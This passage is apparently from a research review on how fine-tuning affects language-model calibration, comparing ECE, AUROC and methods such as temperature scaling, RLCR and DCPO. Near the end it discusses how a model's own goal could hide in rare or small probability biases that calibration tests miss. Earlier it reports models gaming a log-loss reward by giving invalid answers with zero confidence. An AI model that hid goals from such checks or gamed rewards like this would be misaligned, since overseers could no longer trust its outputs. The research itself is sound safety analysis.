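Fine-tuning raised ECE by very different amounts, roughly doubling it for Llama 3.1 70B and multiplying it by seven for Gemma 3 4B. The fine-tuned Gemma model was wrong on 42% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. In each family, the smaller model came out worse. Each developer uses its own multi-stage recipe, and the comparison can't show which stage caused the increase. The sample may also have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most models answered only 285 questions, five for each of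 MMLU's 57 subjects. That is enough to establish the large increases but not to rank models whose ECEs differ by a few hundredths.

The fine-tuned models were still worse calibrated than the base models when asked explicitly for their confidence. The researchers gave each model the four options one at a time and asked how confident it was that the option was right. One measure was the probability of the token "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. By this measure, the average ECE was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the fine-tuned models in the chat format. When the models stated a percentage, the averages were 0.39 and 0.61. The base models' stated percentages were therefore already poorly calibrated, as one would expect if predictive loss calibrates token probabilities but only teaches a model to write percentages as people write them.

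### Answers in the model's own name

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models assign high confidence to whatever appears in the assistant's turn. They showed each model the same question and proposed answer twice, once with the answer as the assistant's reply and once with it in the user's message. The table gives the differences between the two conditions. Positive figures mean the model was more confident or worse calibrated when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

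| How the model expressed confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +16 points | +0.10 | +8 points | +0.08 |
| Stated percentage | +18 points | +0.18 | +11 points | +0.09 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | +27 points | +0.26 | +22 points | +0.11 |

The same pattern appeared in mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options, usually with smaller differences. This pattern is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model trust the user's answer more. Only one of the four options on an MMLU question is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Across the three measures, the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the assistant did.

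Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the model implicitly relies on its own generation process, on the assumption that it would have given a different answer if its confidence in this one had been low. But in the MMLU test, the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. At least part of the effect must therefore come from the label rather than from anything the model worked out. In the percentage version, the wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. A pure predictor might behave similarly, since people tend to stand by an answer they have just given.

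Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, in a position paper on evaluation that presents no new experiments, cite this result to partly explain why instruction-tuned models are overconfident. They also treat hedging and refusing to answer as signs by which users judge a model's confidence. In the experiments above, the stated percentages were worse calibrated than the token probabilities, which users usually cannot see.

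### Asking the same question in different words

A model's confidence can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question, either all to one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

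| Test | Wordings | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

The paper calls this calibration, but AUROC measures only how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. With one wording, the chat model's scores separated them clearly less well than the base model's. Paraphrasing hardly changed the base model's result but closed about half of the chat model's gap. Some information about correctness had therefore survived fine-tuning. When a chat model gives the same answer 12 times, there is no disagreement to measure, but a new wording can reveal that the answer was unstable.

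Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model responds to the meaning of a question and that fine-tuning may tie a model more closely to the question's exact words. Their results give this only limited support, because both models were sensitive to wording and the chat model was only slightly more so. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question and six samples for each, the change of wording accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 34% in the base model's. They calculate that the figure would be about 17% for a model that ignored wording.

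### A model whose calibration improved

Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, reports the clearest case of calibration improving after fine-tuning. On 500 GSM8K word problems, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.65, and the instruction-tuned version had 0.28. Cataneo presents this as a benefit of RLHF, but the comparison covers the developer's whole fine-tuning recipe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

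The study mainly tests whether a model will accept an outside estimate of its reliability. Cataneo told the models how confident they should be and then asked for their confidence. When instructed to report 25%, the tuned model did. When simply asked how confident it was, as a user might ask, it reported an average of 65% despite the same hint. The paper interprets this as a loss of controllability due to RLHF, but its table has no result for the base model under that ordinary question. When Cataneo told the models to choose the lower of two values, the tuned model complied, but the base model reported 90% after a hint of 27%.

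The fall in ECE is large, and nothing in the paper suggests that it is due to sampling error. It is hard to interpret, though, because Cataneo does not report either model's accuracy or say which kind of confidence the ECE is based on.

Across a range of benchmarks, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) also found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning in several models that process both images and text.

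### How accuracy changes the ECE

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\bar c-a.$$

A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by becoming less confident or by getting more answers right.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
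| 40% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 63% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

A model might learn more mathematics but nothing about when it is wrong. Its ECE and Brier score would both fall sharply, and only its AUROC would show that its confidence is still useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so it would not change if a model inflated all of them by the same amount.

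Real models behave much like this invented one. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a study of stated confidence, Llama 3.1 8B got 33% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with an ECE of 0.57. On TriviaQA it got 73% right, with an ECE of 0.20. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 90% on MMLU-Pro and 93% on TriviaQA. Most of the difference in ECE therefore came from question difficulty, although the AUROC was also better on TriviaQA, at 0.65 against 0.51.

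The same arithmetic could explain Cataneo's result. If both versions of Llama-3.2-3B had given every answer with 95% confidence, accuracies of 30% for the base version and 67% for the tuned one would produce the reported ECEs of 0.65 and 0.28. Instruction tuning often makes a small model much better at working through a word problem to a final answer, so a large rise in accuracy would not be surprising. The model's confidence may also have become a better guide to which answers are right, but the ECEs alone aren't enough to tell.

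In the six-model comparison, accuracy has the opposite effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points and ECE by 10. If both versions were overconfident throughout, average confidence must have risen by about 16 points. The rise in ECE understates this increase because the gain in accuracy offset part of it. Accuracy cannot explain Zhu and colleagues' result either, because it stayed roughly stable while SFT changed the ECE.

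Calibration can also improve without any gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MMLU. All eight did barely better than guessing, but the ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models gave lower probabilities to answers they did not know.

### What the ECE counts

The same model and questions can produce different ECEs, depending on how ECE is defined. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes three versions. The usual one uses only the probability of the answer the model rates most likely. A class-wise version uses the probability of every option, and a semantic version uses the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning. Suppose a model always gives one of four options a probability of 100%, is right 60% of the time, and favours no letter. The usual ECE is 0.40, but the class-wise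 ECE is 0.20 because it also averages in the many options to which the model rightly gave no probability.

Papers don't always make clear which version of the Brier score the researchers used. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that their scores for token probabilities cover all four options. But under that definition, a model that is right 58% of the time could not have a Brier score as high as the 0.42 they report for Gemma 3 4B, so the figures presumably cover only the chosen answer.

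Calibration also depends on the task. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), models label texts for qualities such as politeness, emotion or the strength of an argument. On one of these tasks, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.62, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's had an ECE of 0.45. How fine-tuning affected these figures is unknown, because OpenAI has not released the base models for comparison.

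A comparison is most informative when the model family, the questions and the measure of confidence stay fixed and the researchers also report accuracy. The six-model study comes closest to this, and it supports the view that finished chat models usually lose calibration on multiple-choice questions. The studies of single fine-tuning stages are smaller and disagree more, and they do not support a rule that every form of fine-tuning causes the same damage.

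### Diversity of answers

A good predictor should be calibrated, but it should also reproduce the variety in its source. A model can stay calibrated while losing all but one of its ways of solving a problem.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues designed a puzzle in which variety is easy to count. A model has to find a path through a network to a target. Several routes lead there, each made up of words from one category, such as birds or fruits, but in training some routes were shorter and therefore easier. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each puzzle and counted the categories that appeared. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct solution, left the least variety. GRPO also left relatively little, but adding a bonus for using categories absent from the model's other attempts increased variety significantly. Reinforcement learning can therefore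 preserve variety if variety is rewarded.

Researchers often measure variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, but this missed much of the effect because entropy can stay high when a model words the same solution in many ways. In a simpler simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally good regions, GRPO covered both regions whenever it had a KL penalty, while self-distillation settled on the region that the starting model slightly favoured, however strong the penalty was.

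### Fidelity to human text

Zhu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning affects a model's predictions of ordinary writing as well as its answers to questions. They used text from the Pile, a large English collection that developers often use for pretraining. They had the model predict the next token at a random position in a passage and compared its confidence with how often it was right.

All eight Pythia base models had an ECE below 0.1 on this task, and size made little difference. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B's calibration on ordinary text changed in the same direction as its calibration on facts and on MMLU, and fine-tuning on the Alpaca data again did the most harm. The damage therefore extended to next-token prediction, the task the model was pretrained on. Two features of the test weaken this conclusion. Each passage followed the instruction "Finish this sentence:", which may have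 led the tuned model to write in the style of its training examples. The test also scored only the most probable token and did not measure how much predictive loss on human text had risen.

### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future are a hard test for a predictor because the answers aren't in any training text. In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the blogger dynomight gave GPT-4 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, and asked for the probability of each event. Events that GPT-4 rated at 80% happened about 60–75% of the time, and those it rated at 20% happened about 35–40% of the time. It was well calibrated on sports but very badly calibrated on Manifold users' personal plans, which nobody outside their circle could have predicted. dynomight could not rule out that GPT-4 had learned some of the outcomes during later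 training.

In a forecasting tournament on Metaculus from July to October 2023, GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, and the human forecasters had 0.07. GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

These results cover one fine-tuned model from 2023, which its successors have long surpassed. Neither test included the base model, so the results cannot show that fine-tuning reduced forecasting skill. Several readers of dynomight's post assumed it had, because the GPT-4 base model was so well calibrated on MMLU. One reader objected that calibration on MMLU does not carry over to stated percentages, which a base model copies from people. The reader suggested that a fairer test of what pretraining provides would be to describe the situation as the opening of a story, have the base model continue it many times, and count how often the event happens.

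## Whether lost calibration can be recovered, and what it costs

If a chat model assigns 99% probability to its answers but is right 80% of the time, fine-tuning may have erased the base model's information about how likely each answer is to be correct, or it may have only distorted the probabilities that express that information. A developer can correct distorted probabilities with little effort after training, but lost information has to be trained back in, which may reduce accuracy.

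### Correcting with one temperature

A language model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers can divide the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the conversion. The new probabilities are

$$p_T(y)\;\propto\;p(y)^{1/T},$$

which are flatter than the old ones if $T$ is above 1. With two possible answers, this divides the log-odds by $T$. At $T=2.5$, a probability of 95% becomes 76% and a probability of 80% becomes 64%. The most probable answer stays the same, so a model that always gives that answer loses no accuracy.

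*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studies Anthropic base models, but it also reports a quick experiment on a model after RLHF. The model's probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on three different evaluations. Because the same temperature worked on all three, the result suggests that RLHF had changed the model's probabilities in much the same way across tasks. Fitting a separate temperature to each evaluation would have shown little, since one can nearly always find a temperature that lowers average confidence to match accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

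The optimum of KL-penalised training suggests why one temperature can be enough. The following calculation is not from their paper. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the starting model is calibrated and gives A the probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average rewards are then $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B, and the log-odds of A at the optimum are

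$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

Near even odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is approximately $2(2p-1)$, so the second term is about $1/(2\beta)$ times the first. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the log-odds by about $1+1/(2\beta)$, and a temperature equal to that factor undoes the change. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to $\beta=1/3$.

| Before fine-tuning | At the optimum | After correction with $T=2.5$ |
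|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 75% | 93% | 74% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 95% |

The correction is already inexact at 90%, and it leaves the model underconfident in its surest answers. The average rewards of two answers can differ by at most 1, whereas log-odds have no upper limit, so the reward adds proportionally less to answers that were already nearly certain. But the optimum always rises with $p$, so each corrected probability could come from only one original probability. In this idealised case, a developer who fitted a curve instead of a single number could recover all the original probabilities.

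Real rewards don't track accuracy this closely. Suppose the user suggests B, and raters give an extra half point to answers that agree with the user. If A was 60% likely and $\beta=1/3$, the tuned model gives B a probability of 62%. A temperature of 2.5 lowers this to 55%, but B is still right only 40% of the time. No temperature can raise A's probability back above B's.

A very weak penalty causes a different problem. With $\beta=0.01$, a probability of 60% rises to within about a billionth of 1. One could still invert the formula in principle, but computers store probabilities with limited precision. Once a model's reported probability is exactly 1.0, as GPT-4o Mini's often is, no correction curve can recover the original value.

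### More fine-tuning after the damage

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (ICML 2025) attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a fine-tuned model favours one answer over another by a wider margin than people do. For example, if raters prefer the first of two answers 70% of the time, the model might give it 95% of the two answers' combined probability. On multiple-choice tests, the model strongly prefers one option whether or not it is right. The effect appeared in versions of Llama 3.1, Vicuna, Olmo 2 and Mistral.

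The proposed remedy is a further round of supervised fine-tuning that penalises expected calibration error (ECE). In theory, a model in the "calibratable" regime can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while in the "non-calibratable" regime developers must trade accuracy against calibration. The boundary between the two is the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Models fresh from preference training are reported to be in the calibratable regime, but too much further fine-tuning pushes them out of it. For models in the non-calibratable regime, a second version of the method lets developers choose a compromise between accuracy and calibration.

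The definition of calibration does not require such a trade-off for a model that always gives its most probable answer. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the questions in a four-option test. It could assign 70% to its chosen letter every time and split the remaining 30% among the others. Its answers would be the same and its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Any real trade-off must therefore come from limits on how training can change the probabilities without changing the answers, or from a requirement that the model sample its answers instead of choosing the most probable one.

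### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with them, and finally a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

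$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

This is the usual reward of RLVR minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2\;=\;p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model gets its highest expected score, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q=p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Answering A with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.20 for A with complete confidence and 0.16 for B with 40% confidence. PPO-C, the correction to RLHF that Leng and colleagues tested, never made 60% the best confidence to state.

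The theorem does not hold for every proper scoring rule. Let $S(q,z)$ be the penalty, and let a right answer earn $\lambda$ points. An honest model's expected reward rises with $p$ everywhere only if

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for all } p.$$

For the Brier penalty, the left side is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which has no upper limit as $p$ approaches zero. With log loss and $\lambda=1$, a model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, and states 60% confidence, has an expected reward of $0.6-0.673=-0.07$. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence, its reward is exactly 0. The wrong answer therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. With $\lambda=5$ this happens only below about 2%, but no finite $\lambda$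 removes the problem.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and has to predict the next one. It could also give the invalid answer −1. With log loss, the model learned to answer −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, scoring 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE. With the Brier penalty, it got 34% right and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the model trained with log loss didn't collapse this way, and was only slightly less accurate and less calibrated than with the Brier penalty. Removing the reward for correctness was much worse. When a model that had already gone through RLVR was trained on the Brier penalty alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

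### What the reward achieved

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. In the table, the classifier is a second copy of the base model, trained to judge the RLVR model's answers.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
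|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR appears to improve calibration on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. Assuming both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence rose from 93% to 100%. On the unfamiliar tasks, the ECE got worse while accuracy hardly changed, so they show the effect on calibration more clearly.

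RLCR's ECE of 0.03 partly reflects a good match between average confidence and accuracy. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers, though not much. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for RLVR.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Skipping it also cut the output from 249 tokens to 113, close to the RLVR model's 92.

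After the same training, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, but Qwen3-8B still had 0.23. Calibration was also poor on unfamiliar tasks, where stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The researchers also added up the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks.

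### How much knowledge survives

The classifier's low ECE on HotpotQA shows that the question, reasoning and answer together still contain information about whether the answer is right. It does not show that the RLVR model retained this information, because the classifier started from the base model and may have learned during its own training which questions were hard. A simpler classifier that used only the RLVR model's final internal state had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. However, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Adjusting these averages with an increasing function would keep the answers in the same order and could greatly reduce the ECE.

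In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the RLVR algorithm GRPO. On AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 during training. Over five mathematics tests, the AUROC of its token-based confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and that of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53. The token probabilities therefore kept most of their information, while the stated figures, already poor, became almost useless.

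Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their own classifier had an AUROC of only 0.58, and they infer that RLVR had significantly distorted the model's internal representations. But the classifier was given only the log-probabilities of tokens, not the network's internal state or the text it had written, so its poor performance is weak evidence about either. It even did worse than the unprocessed token probabilities.

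These results support distortion more than destruction, at least for token probabilities and at the amounts of training involved.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

RLCR's theorem describes the best possible model, which is both as accurate as it can be and calibrated. Ma and colleagues argue that these two goals still conflict during training when a model is overconfident. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy over many attempts at a question and $c$ its average confidence. They measure calibration by a loss $\ell(c,a)$, such as $(c-a)^2$, and assume that right attempts come with higher confidence than wrong ones. A training step that makes right attempts more common then also makes confident attempts more common, which raises $c$ when it is already too high. Their proposition is that the direction that improves accuracy fastest is therefore negatively aligned with the direction that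 improves calibration fastest.

The proof in their appendix accounts for the rise in $c$ but holds $a$ fixed in the calibration loss, although the step is meant to raise $a$. With squared error, including the rise in $a$ reverses the result. Suppose accuracy is 60% and confidence averages 90%, with an average of 92% on right attempts and 87% on wrong ones. Turning one attempt in a hundred from wrong to right raises accuracy by one percentage point but average confidence by only 0.05 percentage points, so the gap narrows.

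In general, let $R$ be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the attempt's confidence. The alignment between the two directions changes as follows:

$$\underbrace{-2(c-a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)}_{a\text{ held fixed}}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \underbrace{2(c-a)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big]}_{a\text{ allowed to change}}.$$

The covariance equals the variance of $R$ times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong attempts. That difference is always below 1 in an overconfident model, so the second expression is positive. Such a model can become better calibrated by becoming more accurate. The proposition still applies if training compares confidence with a fixed target, such as an accuracy measured earlier.

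The two parts of RLCR's reward conflict when the model's stated confidence, $q$, is low. The Brier penalty alone gives a right answer $2q-1$ points more than a wrong one, and the reward for correctness adds 1, for a total of $2q$. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model honestly states 10% confidence. The Brier penalty then favours a wrong answer by 0.8 points, because the model predicted it would probably be wrong. The reward for correctness outweighs this penalty, but the right answer's net advantage is only 0.2 points, compared with 1 point in RLVR.

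Both results can therefore be true in a sense. The two goals share an optimum because the net advantage of a right answer is never negative. But the push towards that optimum can be weak where the model most needs to improve, and actual training may stop before reaching it. How much this matters also depends on the algorithm. GRPO usually divides the rewards for a group of attempts by their spread, which cancels the weakening if all the attempts state the same confidence, but Damani and colleagues left that division out.

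Stated confidence can also interfere with learning when it differs between attempts. Two right answers with stated confidences of 90% and 30% earn 0.99 and 0.51 points. If training credits every token in an attempt with the total, it reinforces the reasoning behind the first answer more than the reasoning behind the second, even if both were equally good.

Ma and colleagues' figures are compatible with this account. On MATH-500, where most answers were right, RLCR was 90.2% accurate and GRPO 90.4%. On AIME 2024, RLCR was 32.8% accurate and GRPO 42.5%. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and GRPO's accuracy there fell to 40.0% when the prompt also asked for a confidence score.

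### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), avoids this interference by splitting each output in two. The tokens of the reasoning and answer earn the ordinary reward for correctness. The tokens of the confidence score earn a reward of their own,

$$-\left|\,q-\tfrac12\big(\text{group accuracy}+z\big)\right|,$$

where group accuracy is the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. Group accuracy is a steadier guide to the question's difficulty than one outcome, and $z$ teaches the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

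| Qwen3-8B, average over five mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

GRPO's accuracy was 60.4% when the prompt did not request a confidence score, so DCPO did not reduce accuracy. RLCR's accuracy was about four percentage points below that figure, but less than one point below GRPO's with the request. The last row is better evidence of interference than the proposition is, because it shows how accuracy and ECE changed when the researchers removed the separation. The pattern was similar in programming. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a coding test, accuracy was 32.0% after GRPO, 26.7% after RLCR and 31.4% after DCPO.

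However, DCPO's confidence reward can favour a stated confidence that differs from the true chance of being right. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but their reward uses absolute error, which is not strictly proper. Suppose five of eight attempts are right and the model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. The target confidence is 81% for each right attempt and 31% for each wrong one. Absolute error is lowest at the median target, so the reward favours stating 81%, although the true chance is 62.5%. Squared error would be lowest at the mean target, which equals the true chance.

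Damani and colleagues also trained confidence separately, but only after RLVR had finished. They applied the Brier penalty to the analysis and confidence tokens, but not to the reasoning and answer tokens. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62%, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53. RLCR did better on both ECE and AUROC. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model after RLVR may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may each improve the other. DCPO trains both at once with a separate reward for each, so its results are compatible with theirs.

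### Ranking, agreement and confidence in the reasoning

Some newer methods replace or extend the stated confidence. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) aim to rank right attempts at a question above wrong ones by average log-probability per token. They show that GRPO in effect maximises the average gap between right and wrong attempts, which can grow while the ranking gets worse. If one pair's gap widens from 0.5 to 3 while another's goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the average rises, but the second pair is now in the wrong order.

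CAPO uses a loss that has the most effect when a wrong attempt is ranked above a right one, and less once the right attempt is well ahead. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME 2025, the chance of ranking a right attempt above a wrong one was 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO, at similar accuracy. CAPO also uses the starting model's probabilities to filter answers. It ignores right answers whose reasoning the starting model gives a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers whose reasoning it gives a very high probability. CAPO does not try to make probabilities match how often answers are right, so a developer who needs calibrated probabilities would still have to fit a correction afterwards.

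Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train the distribution of sampled answers directly. They object that a model's stated confidence varies even between answers with the same meaning. Their method, CSR, adds a bonus to the correctness reward. For a right attempt, the bonus is the share of other attempts that agree with it, and for a wrong attempt, it is the share that disagree. This should make right answers cluster and wrong ones scatter, so that agreement indicates correctness.

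Training lowered the average ECE over four sets of factual questions from 0.17 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.26 to 0.11 for a Qwen model and from 0.20 to 0.13 for a Mistral model. On HotpotQA, the Llama model's accuracy was 27% with CSR and 31% with RLVR.

CSR's bonus does not directly reward calibrated probabilities. If only two answers are possible and the model gives the right one with probability $x$, the average bonus is $x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot x=x$, the same as the average ordinary reward. In the 60/40 example, the best policy is still to say A every time. The benefit must come from questions with many possible wrong answers, where a model that lacks the answer can spread its guesses among them.

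*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps RLCR's reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. The model loses points for any difference between this and its confidence in the answer when the answer is right, and for having trusted the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE was 0.18 on mathematics, against 0.22 for RLCR, and 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, against 0.20.

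Part of this gain may come from a built-in bias towards caution. If both extra penalties have the same weight $\lambda$, the confidence that earns the most is

$$q=\frac{p}{1+\lambda\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a model that has a 60% chance of being right should state 48%. Understating confidence in this way improves the ECE of an overconfident model, and models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. It would worsen the ECE of a model that was already calibrated.

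### The price in accuracy

Several groups have now compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, so its cost is easier to judge than that of the newer methods.

| Experiment | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
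| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek R1), mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR was less accurate in all six comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.4 percentage points. Damani and colleagues, who designed RLCR, found losses of less than one point. Ma and colleagues and Lee and Lee, who were promoting rival methods, found larger losses in three of their four comparisons. This may partly reflect how carefully each group tuned RLCR, and these two groups also tested on AIME problems, which Damani and colleagues did not. The loss can be avoided or reduced: DCPO matched GRPO, and RL-ARC cut the loss to 0.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 on the Llama model. All these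 models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the loss grows or shrinks in the far larger models that people mostly use.

Better-calibrated confidence can also recover some accuracy. Sampling several answers to each question from the RLCR model and weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave better results than counting all votes equally. Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure based on token probabilities, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained with CAPO solved 38% of AIME problems, compared with 33% for the one trained with GRPO.

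Confidence training still transfers imperfectly to new kinds of question, a problem Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained a base model with 52 billion parameters to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They set the training targets by sampling 30 answers to each question and counting how many were right. A model trained only on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions and could often tell which arithmetic problems it would solve, but its estimates on other tasks were usually too low. Adding arithmetic, programming and word prediction to the training raised its AUROC on GSM8K word problems, which neither version had trained on, from 0.62 to 0.75. Its calibration on those problems also improved, but it went from mostly underestimating its chances to overestimating them.

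## Whether predictive training still governs fine-tuned models

Methods such as RLCR can teach a model to state well-calibrated confidence, but that doesn't turn the model back into a predictor. Human weather forecasters are also well calibrated, and they have goals. For the safety argument, calibration matters only as evidence of what shapes a model's outputs.

### What calibration reveals about goals

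A model can act on a goal of its own (a model-level goal) only through its outputs. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* infers that such a goal would have to bias the model's probabilities in some context. If the probabilities were correct in every context, the goal could have no effect, except in reflective cases, where several different predictions would each come true if made.

No test covers every context, however. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 99% when the right figure is 50%, but only in one context out of a thousand. The error adds 1.6 nats to the loss in that context, but only 0.0016 nats to the average loss and at most 0.0005 to the ECE. In Sahoo's test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the ECE was about 0.025, fifty times that maximum increase.

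A goal could also act through many small biases in a model's predictions. For example, a story might have 100 turning points, each equally likely to go either way, and reach a certain ending if more than half go one way. An unbiased model reaches that ending 46% of the time. A model that gives the favoured direction a 55% probability at each turning point reaches it 82% of the time, though the bias raises its expected log loss by only 0.005 nats per turning point. Pretraining would weakly correct this bias. Training on a reward would not correct it unless the bias lowered the reward.

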